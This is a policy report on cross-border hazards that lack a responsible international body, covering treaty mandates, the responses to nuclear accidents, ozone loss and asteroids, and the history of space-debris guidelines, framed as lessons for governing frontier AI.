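# Risks without an international owner: five earlier cases and what they predict for frontier AI

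## What international mandates cover and how a risk falls between them, 1948 to 1992

Governments deal with dangers that cross borders mostly through treaties and international organisations, and since the 1940s they have divided this work by subject. The World Health Organization (WHO) handles disease, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) handles shipping, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) handles the observation of weather and climate. If a new hazard falls within one of these subjects, an agency is already responsible for it. But years can pass before any agency takes on a hazard that fits no subject or only partly fits several.

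Five such hazards have long histories. Dead satellites and rocket stages have piled up in orbit since the start of the space age. Antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them, spreads through hospitals, farms and rivers, which different agencies oversee. Fishing and mining threaten marine life beyond any country's waters. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could change rainfall in countries that never agreed to it. Gain-of-function research includes experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous, and borders would not contain an escaped virus.

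Each of these has been an orphan risk, a cross-border hazard that no international body is explicitly responsible for preventing. The definition deliberately concerns only responsibility for prevention, so scientists may study an orphan risk closely and several treaties may touch on it. Governments now face the same question of responsibility over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The older hazards are the nearest thing to evidence on how such questions turn out.

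### How a body gets a mandate

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states have given an international body. Most mandates come from treaties. Negotiators agree a text, governments sign it, and countries then ratify it, usually with their parliaments' consent. Once enough countries have ratified the treaty, it enters into force and binds them, but not those that have only signed it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed five ratifications, including those of the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

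A treaty does not bind states that stay out of it. The United States signed the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity but never ratified it, so a convention with 196 parties does not bind one of the countries most able to alter the world's ecosystems. Many treaties also create a conference of the parties (COP), where member states meet regularly to make decisions, and a secretariat to support it, but others create neither.

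A resolution by an existing body is quicker than a new treaty. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which required every UN member to pass laws keeping biological and other weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. No state had to ratify it, and a committee began collecting national reports. But Harris's *Dual-Use Threats* counts 173 reports to the committee by December 2014, most of them about nuclear and chemical measures and few about biological ones.

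Few resolutions carry that legal force. Most are soft law, a term for guidelines, resolutions and declarations that do not legally bind states. Soft law can later become binding. Tian (2024) recounts in *Legal aspects of Active Debris Removal (ADR)* that the UN General Assembly declared nine principles for activities in space in 1963, and that states moved them into the Outer Space Treaty four years later with only minor changes. Soft law can also be all that states agree on. Tian reports that UN members have agreed no new space treaty since the 1970s and have gone back to resolutions and guidelines.

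One reason is the consensus rule, which lets any state block a decision by objecting. A text adopted this way has the standing of one that every state accepted, or at least did not oppose. But the rule also favours vague wording and gives great weight to the least willing government. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added checks on compliance. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, and the effort collapsed.

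An international body may not extend its own mandate much, even when doing so seems sensible. In the 1990s WHO asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law. The court declined to answer in 1996, holding that WHO had authority over the health effects of such weapons but not over the legality of using them.

### What a body can do with a mandate

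Six functions cover most of what international bodies do about a hazard, and hardly any body performs all six.

- Assess: study the hazard and publish the findings. The WMO does this for weather and climate. It has no regulatory capacity beyond that, as Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Governance*, point out.
- Set rules. WHO's annual assembly of member states can adopt health regulations that bind every state except those that opt out in time. For most countries the window for rejecting the latest amendments was ten months.
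- Monitor: check whether states do what they promised. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500 staff and a budget of around €70 million, and it inspects sites. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of three people and no inspections, according to Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*.
- Enforce: impose a cost on a state that breaks the rules. The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force against any country, provided that none of its five permanent members uses its veto.
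- Respond: act once harm has begun. WHO can declare an international health emergency and recommend measures to its members.
- Pay: finance prevention or compensate victims. The Green Climate Fund, the main fund under the climate treaties, had committed $5.2 billion to 111 projects at the time of Rhodes and Kemp's survey.

States seem more willing to let international bodies assess risks and help in emergencies than to let them make rules, carry out inspections and impose penalties. An assessment leaves a government free to do as it likes, and help in an emergency is welcome, but rules, inspections and penalties reduce its freedom. Prevention most needs these last three functions, so a hazard can have a well-staffed body writing excellent reports about it and still have no international owner.

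### Three ways to have no owner

A risk may fall under no mandate. For decades, for example, no international body was responsible for managing the genetic material of deep-sea organisms.

A split mandate divides responsibility for a hazard among several bodies, none of which is responsible for the whole. WHO covers drug-resistant microbes in people, the World Organisation for Animal Health covers them in livestock, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization covers them in crops and food. Each is a partial owner, a body whose mandate covers one aspect of a hazard. Scholars call this arrangement a regime complex, a set of overlapping treaties and bodies on one issue with no single body in charge. Rhodes and Kemp use the phrase "a constellation of institutions addressing the same international issue". A regime complex can work tolerably well if its members share information and somebody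 takes the lead, but the arrangement guarantees neither.

The remaining possibility is that states give a body a mandate over the right subject but withhold the powers it would need for prevention, as with the WMO and weather modification.

Ruddigkeit and colleagues make a related distinction between governance "gaps" and governance "deficits". A gap is the absence of any norm or institution for some impact of an activity, while a deficit is a weakness in an existing institution, such as missing members or missing enforcement. They object to calling every deficit a gap, because deficits are normal in environmental law and any new treaty would probably have them too. Their objection is fair, and the distinction affects the remedy. A hazard with no mandate needs a new text, whereas a split mandate may need only a lead agency and a budget for coordination. Adding powers to a weak mandate is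 usually hardest, because states withheld those powers deliberately. But a deficit in the power to prevent a hazard leaves it as unprevented as a gap does, so the definition of an orphan risk depends on prevention rather than coverage.

### Where the founding texts stop

The main texts date from 1948 to 1992 and were mostly written in response to harms that had already occurred. Each text therefore limits its coverage in a way that made sense for the harm it addressed, and the kinds of limit are quite different.

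WHO's constitution came into force in 1948 with the broad objective of the "highest possible level of health" for all peoples, but WHO's rules were much narrower. The International Health Regulations of 1969 covered six diseases, and by 1981 amendments had cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a summary by PAHO, WHO's partner organisation in the Americas. Member states called for a wider text in 1995, and the 2005 revision replaced the list with any potential public health emergency of international concern.

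The current wording of the regulations, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), defines disease as a harmful illness "irrespective of origin or source", so it covers an outbreak that starts in a laboratory as well as one that starts in a market. The regulations aim to prevent and control "the international spread of disease", by means "restricted to public health risks". They do not cover the oversight of research. A laboratory does not need permission under them for a dangerous experiment, although a lawyer might argue that the experiment is "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", a phrase from the definition of an event. The regulations define WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice", even in an emergency.

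The Outer Space Treaty defines its scope by activities and objects rather than illness. Article VI, in the United Nations (2002) edition, makes each state responsible for what its nationals do in space, including private companies, and requires it to provide "authorization and continuing supervision". Article IX requires states to show "due regard" for one another's interests, avoid the "harmful contamination" of space and consult before any activity that might cause "potentially harmful interference". The state planning the activity judges for itself whether it has reason to expect interference. Other states may request consultations if they are worried, but no agency hears their complaints.

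The Liability Convention of 1972 added rules on compensation. A state must pay for damage its space object does on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if it was not careless, but for damage in orbit only if it was at fault. If diplomacy fails, the two sides can set up a three-member claims commission, whose award is a recommendation unless both have agreed to be bound by it. The definition of "space object" includes component parts, which should cover a fragment, but "damage" means death, injury, ill health or the loss of property.

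Tian concludes that binding space law imposes no clear obligation on states to limit debris or clean it up. A country that abandons a rocket stage in a crowded orbit has damaged nobody's property until something hits the stage. The victim must then trace the piece to its launcher and prove fault.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, bases its ban on purpose because the same microbes can be used to make vaccines and weapons. Parties may not develop or keep biological agents whose type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This wording covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972, but it also exempts scientists with peaceful aims. Harris gives the case of Australian researchers who were looking for a contraceptive to control mice and unexpectedly produced a lethal mousepox virus. The ban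 did not apply because their purpose was peaceful, although the result they published in February 2001 showed how somebody might build a more virulent pathogen.

The London Convention, adopted in December 1972, covers the dumping of waste at sea. The copy held by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, defines dumping as "any deliberate disposal at sea of wastes or other matter" from ships, aircraft or platforms. Parties ban the dumping of the most hazardous materials and require permits for the rest. The definition excludes placing matter in the sea "for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof", provided this does not conflict with the convention's aims. The text in the Tractatenblad (1973), the Dutch official treaty series, also excludes waste from seabed mining.

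The purpose exception is harmless for cables and research instruments, but it leaves unclear whether the convention covers someone who pours iron into the ocean to make plankton grow, a scheme that arrived decades later. In 1996 the parties adopted a protocol to replace the convention in time. The protocol reverses the burden by requiring states to prohibit all dumping except of materials on a short permitted list, but it still centres on disposal.

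The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, known as ENMOD, followed American attempts to use the weather as a weapon in Vietnam. It bars parties from using techniques that alter the environment against one another, for military or other hostile purposes, if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Any one of the three is enough, although Ruddigkeit and colleagues paraphrase the test with "and". The ban does not cover peaceful use, which the preamble praises as a way to improve "the interrelationship of man and nature". Ruddigkeit and colleagues count 78 states as parties, including China and the United States.

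The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 divides the sea into zones. A coastal state controls resources out to 200 nautical miles. The high seas beyond are open to all, and below them is "the Area", the seabed "beyond the limits of national jurisdiction". The International Seabed Authority manages the Area, but its mandate covers only "solid, liquid or gaseous mineral resources", so it has no authority over a company that collects microbes from a deep-sea vent to patent their enzymes. Every party has a general duty to protect the marine environment wherever it operates, but the convention gives no body the job of applying that duty to life in the high seas as a whole.

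The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 left this gap open, although it was a natural place to close it. A party's duties to conserve species and ecosystems apply in areas "within the limits of its national jurisdiction". Beyond those limits, they cover only activities that the state itself controls. A party must therefore watch what its own ships do to a coral reef on the high seas, but the convention makes no party responsible for conserving the reef itself.

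The objective of the climate convention of the same year is "stabilization of greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere" at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. Governments had good reason to focus on the cause of the warming, but as a result the treaty has no definite provision on lowering the temperature by blocking some of the sunlight while leaving the gases where they are.

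### A civilian project in the stratosphere

Stratospheric aerosol injection, the most discussed form of solar geoengineering, would use aircraft to spray fine sulphate particles at an altitude of about 20 kilometres. The particles would reflect a little sunlight and cool the planet slightly. A government agency, or a company with a government licence, could do this with good intentions and no military sponsor. The effects would be global but uneven. Some regions would get less rain, the ozone layer might thin, and temperatures would rise suddenly if the spraying stopped abruptly.

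Several of the treaties do not cover the release of particles into the stratosphere from aircraft. The stratosphere ends at about 50 kilometres, below any boundary that states commonly use for outer space, and an aircraft is not a space object, so neither space treaty applies. The Biological Weapons Convention covers living agents and toxins, and the particles are neither. The London Convention covers dumping from aircraft, but dumping means deliberate disposal at sea. Some of the particles will end up in the sea, but the operator releases them to stay in the air for as long as possible.

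The health regulations would matter only if people fell ill. Their definitions cover toxic agents, so WHO could in principle declare an emergency and recommend protective measures, but it could not order the pilots to land.

ENMOD comes closest to covering the activity itself. Spraying the stratosphere to cool the Earth is clearly environmental modification, but the project is civilian and ENMOD bans only hostile use. Ruddigkeit and colleagues report that lawyers disagree about what "hostile" means. Some confine it to armed conflict, while others think that deployment against the wishes of harmed neighbours might qualify even without a weapon. On the narrower reading, the project is lawful under ENMOD however much damage it does.

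The law of the sea applies to some of the project's consequences. Its definition of pollution includes substances that people introduce into the sea "directly or indirectly", and parties must also control pollution that arrives through the air, so a state could complain about harmful fallout. The biodiversity convention reaches further, because parties must ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment beyond their borders. In 2010 its conference of the parties also adopted a cautionary decision on geoengineering, but the decision does not legally bind states, and the United States is not a party to the convention. The project does not change greenhouse gas concentrations, so it neither helps to meet the climate convention's objective nor plainly breaches the convention.

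Other institutions cover parts of the risk. The 198 parties to the ozone treaties must act against human activities likely to harm the ozone layer, and the treaties' scientific panel has already assessed aerosol injection. The WMO has the expertise on rainfall. The Security Council could declare the project a threat to peace, but such a resolution seems very unlikely to pass if the sponsor is a permanent member, which could veto it, or an ally of one.

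Scholars have reached opposite conclusions about whether these treaties govern solar geoengineering. Ruddigkeit and colleagues argue that it "is not an ungoverned space", because existing law already covers most of the impacts. Rhodes and Kemp see "no explicit international governance" and call the relevant treaties unplanned, incidental and piecemeal. They largely agree on the facts but differ on whether a body that governs an effect also governs the activity that causes it.

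Ruddigkeit and colleagues make a serious case that existing treaties are nearly enough, at least where the aim is to stop deployment. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of other relevant rules that bind the same parties. A body set up to approve spraying could not ignore the ozone treaties or the biodiversity convention. Neither would automatically give way to it, since treaties with different purposes do not override one another merely because one is more specific. Approval would have to satisfy all of them, so any one could be grounds for refusal. They add that overlapping mandates work as checks and balances against a reckless project.

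A refusal is effective only if somebody has the power to enforce it. The same article notes that the WMO cannot regulate, that the biodiversity convention has no effective control mechanism, and that vetoes may paralyse the Security Council. A government that had decided to spray would meet many objections, but perhaps nothing would stop it. Solar geoengineering has an unusually large number of partial owners, but none is explicitly responsible for prevention.

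Partial owners may also make a single owner less likely. Ruddigkeit and colleagues think that creating an authority above all the existing treaties would be a constitutional leap that states will not take. They cite the proposal for a World Environment Organisation. After it failed, the UN Environment Programme could still only encourage other agencies to act, not direct them.

### Five dates for measuring delay

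This report compares the hazards by dating the same five events in each case: the first widely noticed warning, the first non-binding text, the first binding text, its entry into force, and the first measured effect on the hazard. The lag to each later event is the number of years since the warning.

The date of the warning is the least certain of the five. A specialist paper may appear a decade before the public pays attention, and dating the warning from the paper would make every lag ten years longer. The texts are easier to date, though the date of the binding text may not show how much bargaining came before it. For space activities in general, the UN General Assembly adopted its declaration in December 1963 and approved the treaty three years later, in December 1966, but much of the work had already been done in the declaration.

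How quickly a treaty enters into force depends heavily on the number of ratifications it requires. The Liability Convention needed five and had them about five months after it opened for signature. The Law of the Sea Convention needed sixty and took nearly twelve years. The London Protocol, adopted in November 1996, took more than nine years; IMO's *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* gives 2006 as the year it entered into force.

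A measured effect is a change in the hazard itself, such as fewer fragments in orbit or less of a chemical in the air. Many texts never produce one, and a hazard can grow while a treaty against it is in force. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force on 26 March 1975 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*). The Soviet Union was a party, but according to Harris it expanded its biological weapons programme after the treaty was concluded, to some 65,000 workers at the peak, and the outside world began to learn of this only in the late 1980s, when scientists from the programme defected.

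## Three hazards that found an owner quickly: nuclear accidents, ozone loss and asteroids

A delay of decades would not set orphan risks apart if every new hazard took decades to assign to an international body. Nuclear accidents, ozone loss and asteroid impacts are the comparison cases, because governments assigned each to such a body within months or a few years of some turning point. How quick these assignments look depends a good deal on the turning point chosen.

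### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. Soviet authorities waited nearly three days before disclosing it. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked agency for civilian nuclear power, called for treaties on accident warning and emergency assistance. Experts from 62 states drafted both in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The warning treaty, which needed the consent of only three states, entered into force on 27 October, and the assistance treaty followed in February 1987.

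The drafters could draw on guidelines that the IAEA had produced in 1983 and 1984 on mutual help and on which accidents to report, as Szasz (1986) points out in his note to *Conventions on Nuclear Accidents*. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) recounts that the Soviet Union had helped to write the reporting guidelines, which became the basis of the warning treaty. Those guidelines had not made Moscow report Chernobyl. When a journalist asked what the new treaty would have changed, Hans Blix, the agency's director general, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

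The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) imposes a narrow duty. A state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where, and then supply data on the release, the weather and its own protective measures. The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and the release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. Italy's expert complained that the state where the accident happened would judge both conditions. He wanted a duty to report any significant release, and he declined to join the consensus on the treaty's scope.

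His complaint seems more justified in light of the Soviet explanation. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said the delay occurred because officials did not grasp the scale of the accident or realise that contamination would leave the country. If that was true, the treaty might have changed nothing in the first days, since it relies on the same officials to make that judgement.

A dispute over nuclear weapons nearly blocked the treaty. Until the day before the drafters finished, the American expert had instructions to oppose any wording that covered weapons. As a compromise, the drafters included an article under which parties "may notify" other states of accidents outside the treaty's scope. The five recognised nuclear powers then made a non-binding pledge to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour.

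The assistance treaty gives states even more discretion. Under the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), a state that receives a request for help must promptly decide whether it can give any and on what terms, but it has no duty to agree. The affected state directs the work on its own territory, grants the helpers legal immunity and reimburses them unless they waive the cost. The IAEA passes on requests and coordinates the help if the affected state asks.

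Neither treaty contains a rule on how to build or run a reactor. Belgium's delegate told the IAEA conference that the fallout had exposed a lack of organised information exchange, common standards for contaminated food and shared safety criteria for nuclear plants. The two treaties dealt with the first of these. For the rest, the agency planned to raise its voluntary inspections from three a year to about twelve in 1987, and Blix said it would consider mandatory minimum standards. The treaties also did not make anyone pay for fallout damage. West European governments put their losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Soviet Union refused to discuss compensation. The IAEA had become responsible for accident warnings and, more loosely, for relief, while each government remained responsible for preventing accidents.

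### Ozone loss

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) was two years old and could take on a new subject. Experts it convened adopted a non-binding research plan in 1977, and several governments restricted CFCs at home.

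On 22 March 1985, eleven years after the warning, states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It did not limit any chemicals. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the convention gave governments a legal framework for negotiating limits later and set up a secretariat under UNEP. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply each spring, a loss that became known as the ozone hole. Scientists had not yet settled the cause when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirty months after the Vienna Convention. The protocol entered into force in 1989.

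The first deal was modest. According to SPREP (2026), the Pacific islands' environment agency, it required only developed countries to cut CFCs by 50 per cent and freeze halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. But the protocol also required regular reviews of the science, which the parties used to tighten the limits until they reached a near-total phase-out.

The Montreal Protocol's trade measures penalized countries that stayed out. Article 4 restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined, and border controls also cover devices containing them, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. A company could not easily move to a non-member and sell back to members, and a non-member risked losing its own supply. That threat was credible because a few chemical companies,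 the largest being DuPont of the United States, made most of the world's CFCs in a few industrial countries. Once those countries had joined, non-members had few places left to buy CFCs.

Many developing countries did not join at first because they had used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals and saw no reason to pay for replacing them. The protocol gave them extra time to comply, and from 1991 a Multilateral Fund paid for technical help and factory conversions in countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. The fund has since supported more than 8,600 projects, and every UN member has joined the protocol.

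UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that consumption of ozone-depleting substances had fallen by about 98 per cent by 2011, and by more than 87 per cent in developing countries. UNEP hosts the secretariat and has an interest in reporting success, but air measurements support its account, showing that chlorine from these chemicals in the lower atmosphere has been declining since the mid-1990s. The ozone layer is recovering slowly and is projected to return to 1980 levels around 2040 for much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

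### Asteroids

On 15 February 2013 a rock about 19 metres wide exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,200 people. That December the UN General Assembly welcomed a set of recommendations, drawn up before the explosion, for an international response to asteroids. By early 2014 two new groups were taking shape.

The UN held a conference on asteroids in 1995, according to the UN Information Service. A UN space conference in 1999 asked for better coordination, and in 2001 the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) set up an expert team. The team's final report, UN COPUOS's *Near-Earth objects, 2012-2013* (2012), is dated 17 December 2012, two months before the Chelyabinsk explosion. On the day of the explosion, a COPUOS subcommittee was meeting in Vienna with the team's recommendations on its agenda.

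Even the team partly formalised what astronomers already did. In October 2008 an American survey spotted a three-metre asteroid 20 hours before it hit the atmosphere. Twenty-seven observers sent in 589 measurements, and six hours before entry NASA, the US space agency, announced the place, over northern Sudan, and the time, which was accurate to two seconds.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) now pools such observations and issues the alerts. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of space agencies, studies how to deflect an object. They agreed on the following thresholds in 2017, set out in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*:

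- IAWN issues a warning if an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth.
- Planning on the ground should begin if an object larger than 20 metres has more than a 10 per cent chance of hitting within 20 years.
- SMPAG starts planning missions if an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting within 50 years.

The procedure had its first real use on 29 January 2025, when IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a 1.3 per cent probability of impact. SMPAG judged it too early to act. Within four weeks, more observations had cut the probability to 0.004 per cent, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) withdrew the warning. The observations, calculations and messages to governments all went as planned.

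The plan lacks a decision-maker. IAWN operates independently of the UN, SMPAG only advises, and no treaty obliges any state to launch a mission or to refrain from one. In 2012 the expert team recognised that governments might have to choose before they knew whether an asteroid would hit, and that trying to deflect it could temporarily raise the danger for people who had not been in its path. It also recognised that the threatened countries might have no space programme. The team said the UN "could be called on to facilitate" a decision, which leaves open who would make it.

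The groups also depend heavily on the United States. NASA funds most of the asteroid search and the clearing house for observations, and Rhodes and Kemp worry that the work could be interrupted if a major partner withdraws. They find that detection is well covered but preparation for an actual impact is much less so.

### What made the speed possible

The five dates from the previous section give these lags, in brackets, counted from the warning.

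| | Nuclear accidents | Ozone loss | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | April 1986 | 1974 | 1995 |
| First non-binding text | 1983–84, before the warning | 1977 (3 years) | 2013 (18 years) |
| First binding text | September 1986 (5 months) | 1985 (11 years); first limits 1987 (13 years) | None |
| Entry into force | October 1986 (6 months) | 1988 (14 years); limits 1989 (15 years) | None |
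| First measured effect | None shown | Mid-1990s (about 20 years) | None shown |

Some of these starting points are debatable. Counting from the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania would lengthen the nuclear interval from five months to seven years. The asteroid date is only the year of the first UN conference, and the 2013 entry is the first text that contains a procedure. On any reasonable count, though, no hazard except nuclear accidents went from warning to treaty in months. The response to ozone loss was quick only after 1985.

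A visible disaster is the obvious explanation for why a hazard finds an owner quickly, and it fits Chernobyl well. The IAEA already covered the subject and had draft rules before April 1986, but governments were not willing to be bound by them. Hungary's delegate told the IAEA conference it was sad that the world had needed a major accident to reach even a preliminary consensus.

The ozone hole fits less neatly, because states had signed the Vienna Convention before they heard of it. The hole probably helped turn that framework into limits, but no one had died and the cause was still in dispute. The Chelyabinsk explosion fits worst, because COPUOS had endorsed a workplan in 2011 that scheduled agreement on asteroid procedures for 2013. The explosion brought the subject to public attention, and SMPAG credits it with the low 20-metre threshold for planning on the ground, but the timetable would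 very likely have held without it.

Another explanation is that only a few actors had to change what they did, and that the change was cheap. Ozone is the strongest case. A few companies made the chemicals, they could develop substitutes, and the fund paid the countries that could least afford to switch. This also accounts for what the other two arrangements leave out. Reporting an accident embarrasses a government but costs it very little money, so states accepted that duty. They put off binding reactor standards and liability, which would have cost far more. Tracking asteroids is also cheap, no industry profits from asteroids, and the subcommittee insisted that the new groups come at no cost, according to a Secure World Foundation (2014) statement. Deflecting an asteroid would bring expense and disputes, and the agreed procedure stops at that point.

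All three hazards had an existing body with a related mandate, which may have helped most with drafting. The IAEA, UNEP and COPUOS could each call meetings, supply a secretariat and keep experts working through years when few politicians were interested. When political interest grew, a text or most of one was ready. But the IAEA's guidelines went unheeded for two years before Chernobyl, and COPUOS has never produced a binding rule on asteroids, so a suitable body is not enough to make states accept obligations. Several of the orphan risks also had suitable bodies, including space debris, which had the same committee as asteroids.

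## Space debris, 1978 to 2026

COPUOS, the UN committee that approved the asteroid procedure, has had space debris on its agenda since 1994. Its members have adopted two sets of voluntary guidelines but no treaty, and no international body is responsible for removing the debris already in orbit.

### Why debris can multiply by itself

American researchers began to study debris in the early 1960s, according to the European Space Agency's annual survey of objects in orbit (ESA, 2026). In the 1970s most specialists still assumed that the US military was tracking everything large enough to matter. In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, argued that satellites would start to hit one another as their numbers grew, and that the fragments would cause more collisions until a belt of debris surrounded the Earth. Engineers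 now call this runaway process Kessler syndrome. Kessler and Cour-Palais expected collisions to become a significant source of debris from about 2000.

A simple model shows why collisions increase faster than the number of objects in orbit. Suppose a shell of space with volume V holds N objects on crossing orbits. In a year, each object sweeps out a tube of volume s, which is its cross-section times its speed relative to the others times one year. Its chance of hitting something that year is about N × s / V. There are N objects, and every collision involves two of them, so the shell has about N² × s / 2V collisions a year. Doubling the number of objects therefore quadruples the number of collisions.

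As a rough illustration, an object with a cross-section of 10 square metres and a relative speed of 10 kilometres a second sweeps about 3,200 cubic kilometres a year. The shell between 700 and 900 kilometres up has a volume of about 130 billion cubic kilometres. If it holds 3,000 such objects, each has roughly a 1 in 14,000 chance of a collision each year, which any single operator might ignore, but the shell as a whole has a collision about every nine years. With 6,000 objects, it has one about every two years.

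Drag from the thin upper atmosphere slows objects until they fall and burn up, removing a roughly fixed share, d, of them each year. If each collision leaves F lasting fragments, drag and collisions balance when N = 2Vd / (F × s). Below that number, the population shrinks towards whatever level new launches sustain. Above it, collisions add fragments faster than drag removes them, so the population grows even without new launches.

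The model treats all objects as alike, but the risk they pose depends on their size and altitude. A collision between two flecks of paint produces almost no debris, while a ten-centimetre fragment can shatter a one-tonne satellite, so detailed simulations follow large and small objects separately. Drag clears a dead satellite from an altitude of 500 kilometres within years but may take centuries at 850 kilometres.

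ESA's simulations suggest that collisions in low Earth orbit, the region below 2,000 kilometres, would increase the amount of debris even if launches stopped now. ESA expects any cascade of collisions to unfold over centuries, so each government can reasonably expect its successors to face most of the damage.

### Guidelines from the space agencies

NASA held the first conference devoted to debris in 1982 and then began exchanging data with other agencies. In 1993 the European, Japanese, Russian and American agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), and nine more have joined since, including China's and India's. It is a technical forum, and no treaty gives it a mandate.

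Engineers had dealt with some causes of debris before the IADC existed. Several upper stages of the American Delta rocket exploded because they still held propellant, and in 1981 the operators began burning off what was left. Europe's Ariane programme introduced a similar fix in 1990. An IADC working group began turning such practices into common guidelines in October 1999. The agencies adopted them by consensus in October 2002, 24 years after Kessler and Cour-Palais's warning, and presented them to COPUOS the following February, according to the UN's space office, UNOOSA.

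The current guidelines, IADC (2025), describe "existing practices" chosen with an emphasis on cost-effectiveness. Operators should avoid releasing debris in normal use, prevent explosions by emptying tanks and disconnecting batteries, avoid collisions, and clear busy orbits when a mission ends. A satellite in low orbit should fall back to Earth within 25 years of the end of its mission. One in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, should climb at least 235 kilometres, plus an allowance for the pressure of sunlight, to a "graveyard" orbit. The allowance depends on the satellite's area and mass, and is typically a few tens of kilometres.

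This is far more precise than anything in the space treaties, but it is worded throughout as a recommendation, using "should". COPUOS based its own guidelines on the IADC's, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the COPUOS version on 22 December 2007.

### The break-ups of 2007 and 2009

On 11 January that year, China had tested an anti-satellite missile on one of its own weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, at an altitude of about 850 kilometres, causing the worst break-up on record. China's space agency belonged to the IADC, whose guidelines already advised against destroying satellites where the fragments would stay in orbit for a long time.

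Only one of the 190 known break-ups between 1961 and 2006 produced more than 500 catalogued pieces, according to Liou and Anz-Meador in *An analysis of recent major breakups in the low Earth orbit region*. Fengyun-1C produced about 3,500 by the count of Orbital Radar, an unofficial tracking site, and raised the number of catalogued objects in low orbit by about a quarter. Some 2,800 of the pieces were still in orbit in early 2026.

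On 10 February 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, hit Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, about 780 kilometres above the Earth. NASA's history of break-ups describes it as the first accidental collision between two intact spacecraft. It came nine years later than Kessler and Cour-Palais had suggested. Orbital Radar lists 1,714 catalogued fragments from the Russian satellite and 656 from the American one. Iridium 33 could perhaps have moved out of the way, but its operator had no warning that was confident enough to act on.

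COPUOS could do little except hear reports. At its meeting that June, the United States said its military was building the capacity to check more satellites for possible collisions, according to NASA's newsletter Orbital Debris Quarterly News. The practical response to the collision was therefore a national warning service.

Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test in November 2021. The satellite was orbiting below 500 kilometres, and many fragments fell back to Earth within about a year. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on states to stop destructive tests of this kind, but the resolution is not binding, and China and Russia voted against it.

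### The updates of 2019 and 2025

In 2019, COPUOS adopted a broader set of guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. They cover national regulation, operational safety, help for newer space nations, and research. One is to raise public awareness, and ESA publishes its annual survey partly in response.

The IADC revised its guidelines in January 2025. A new section covers constellations, the fleets of hundreds or thousands of satellites that companies have launched since 2019. It recommends enough separation between satellites and between neighbouring fleets, and encourages operators to test unreliable craft in low, sparsely used orbits first. The revision also set a goal of 99 per cent for successful disposal, above the 90 per cent minimum.

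The IADC, which works by consensus, kept 25 years as the general limit, although by then ESA had cut it to five years for its own projects and the United States had done the same for commercial satellites. The IADC says that a large constellation may need a shorter limit and that many operators already aim for weeks or months.

### What the voluntary rules have achieved

ESA lists 44,964 objects in orbit at the end of 2025, including 16,946 satellites and other payloads, working or dead. Using a model, it estimates that another 1.2 million or so pieces between one and ten centimetres across were in orbit in August 2024. These are mostly too small to track but can disable a satellite. The number of active satellites rose from 1,400 in 2015 to more than 11,000 in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

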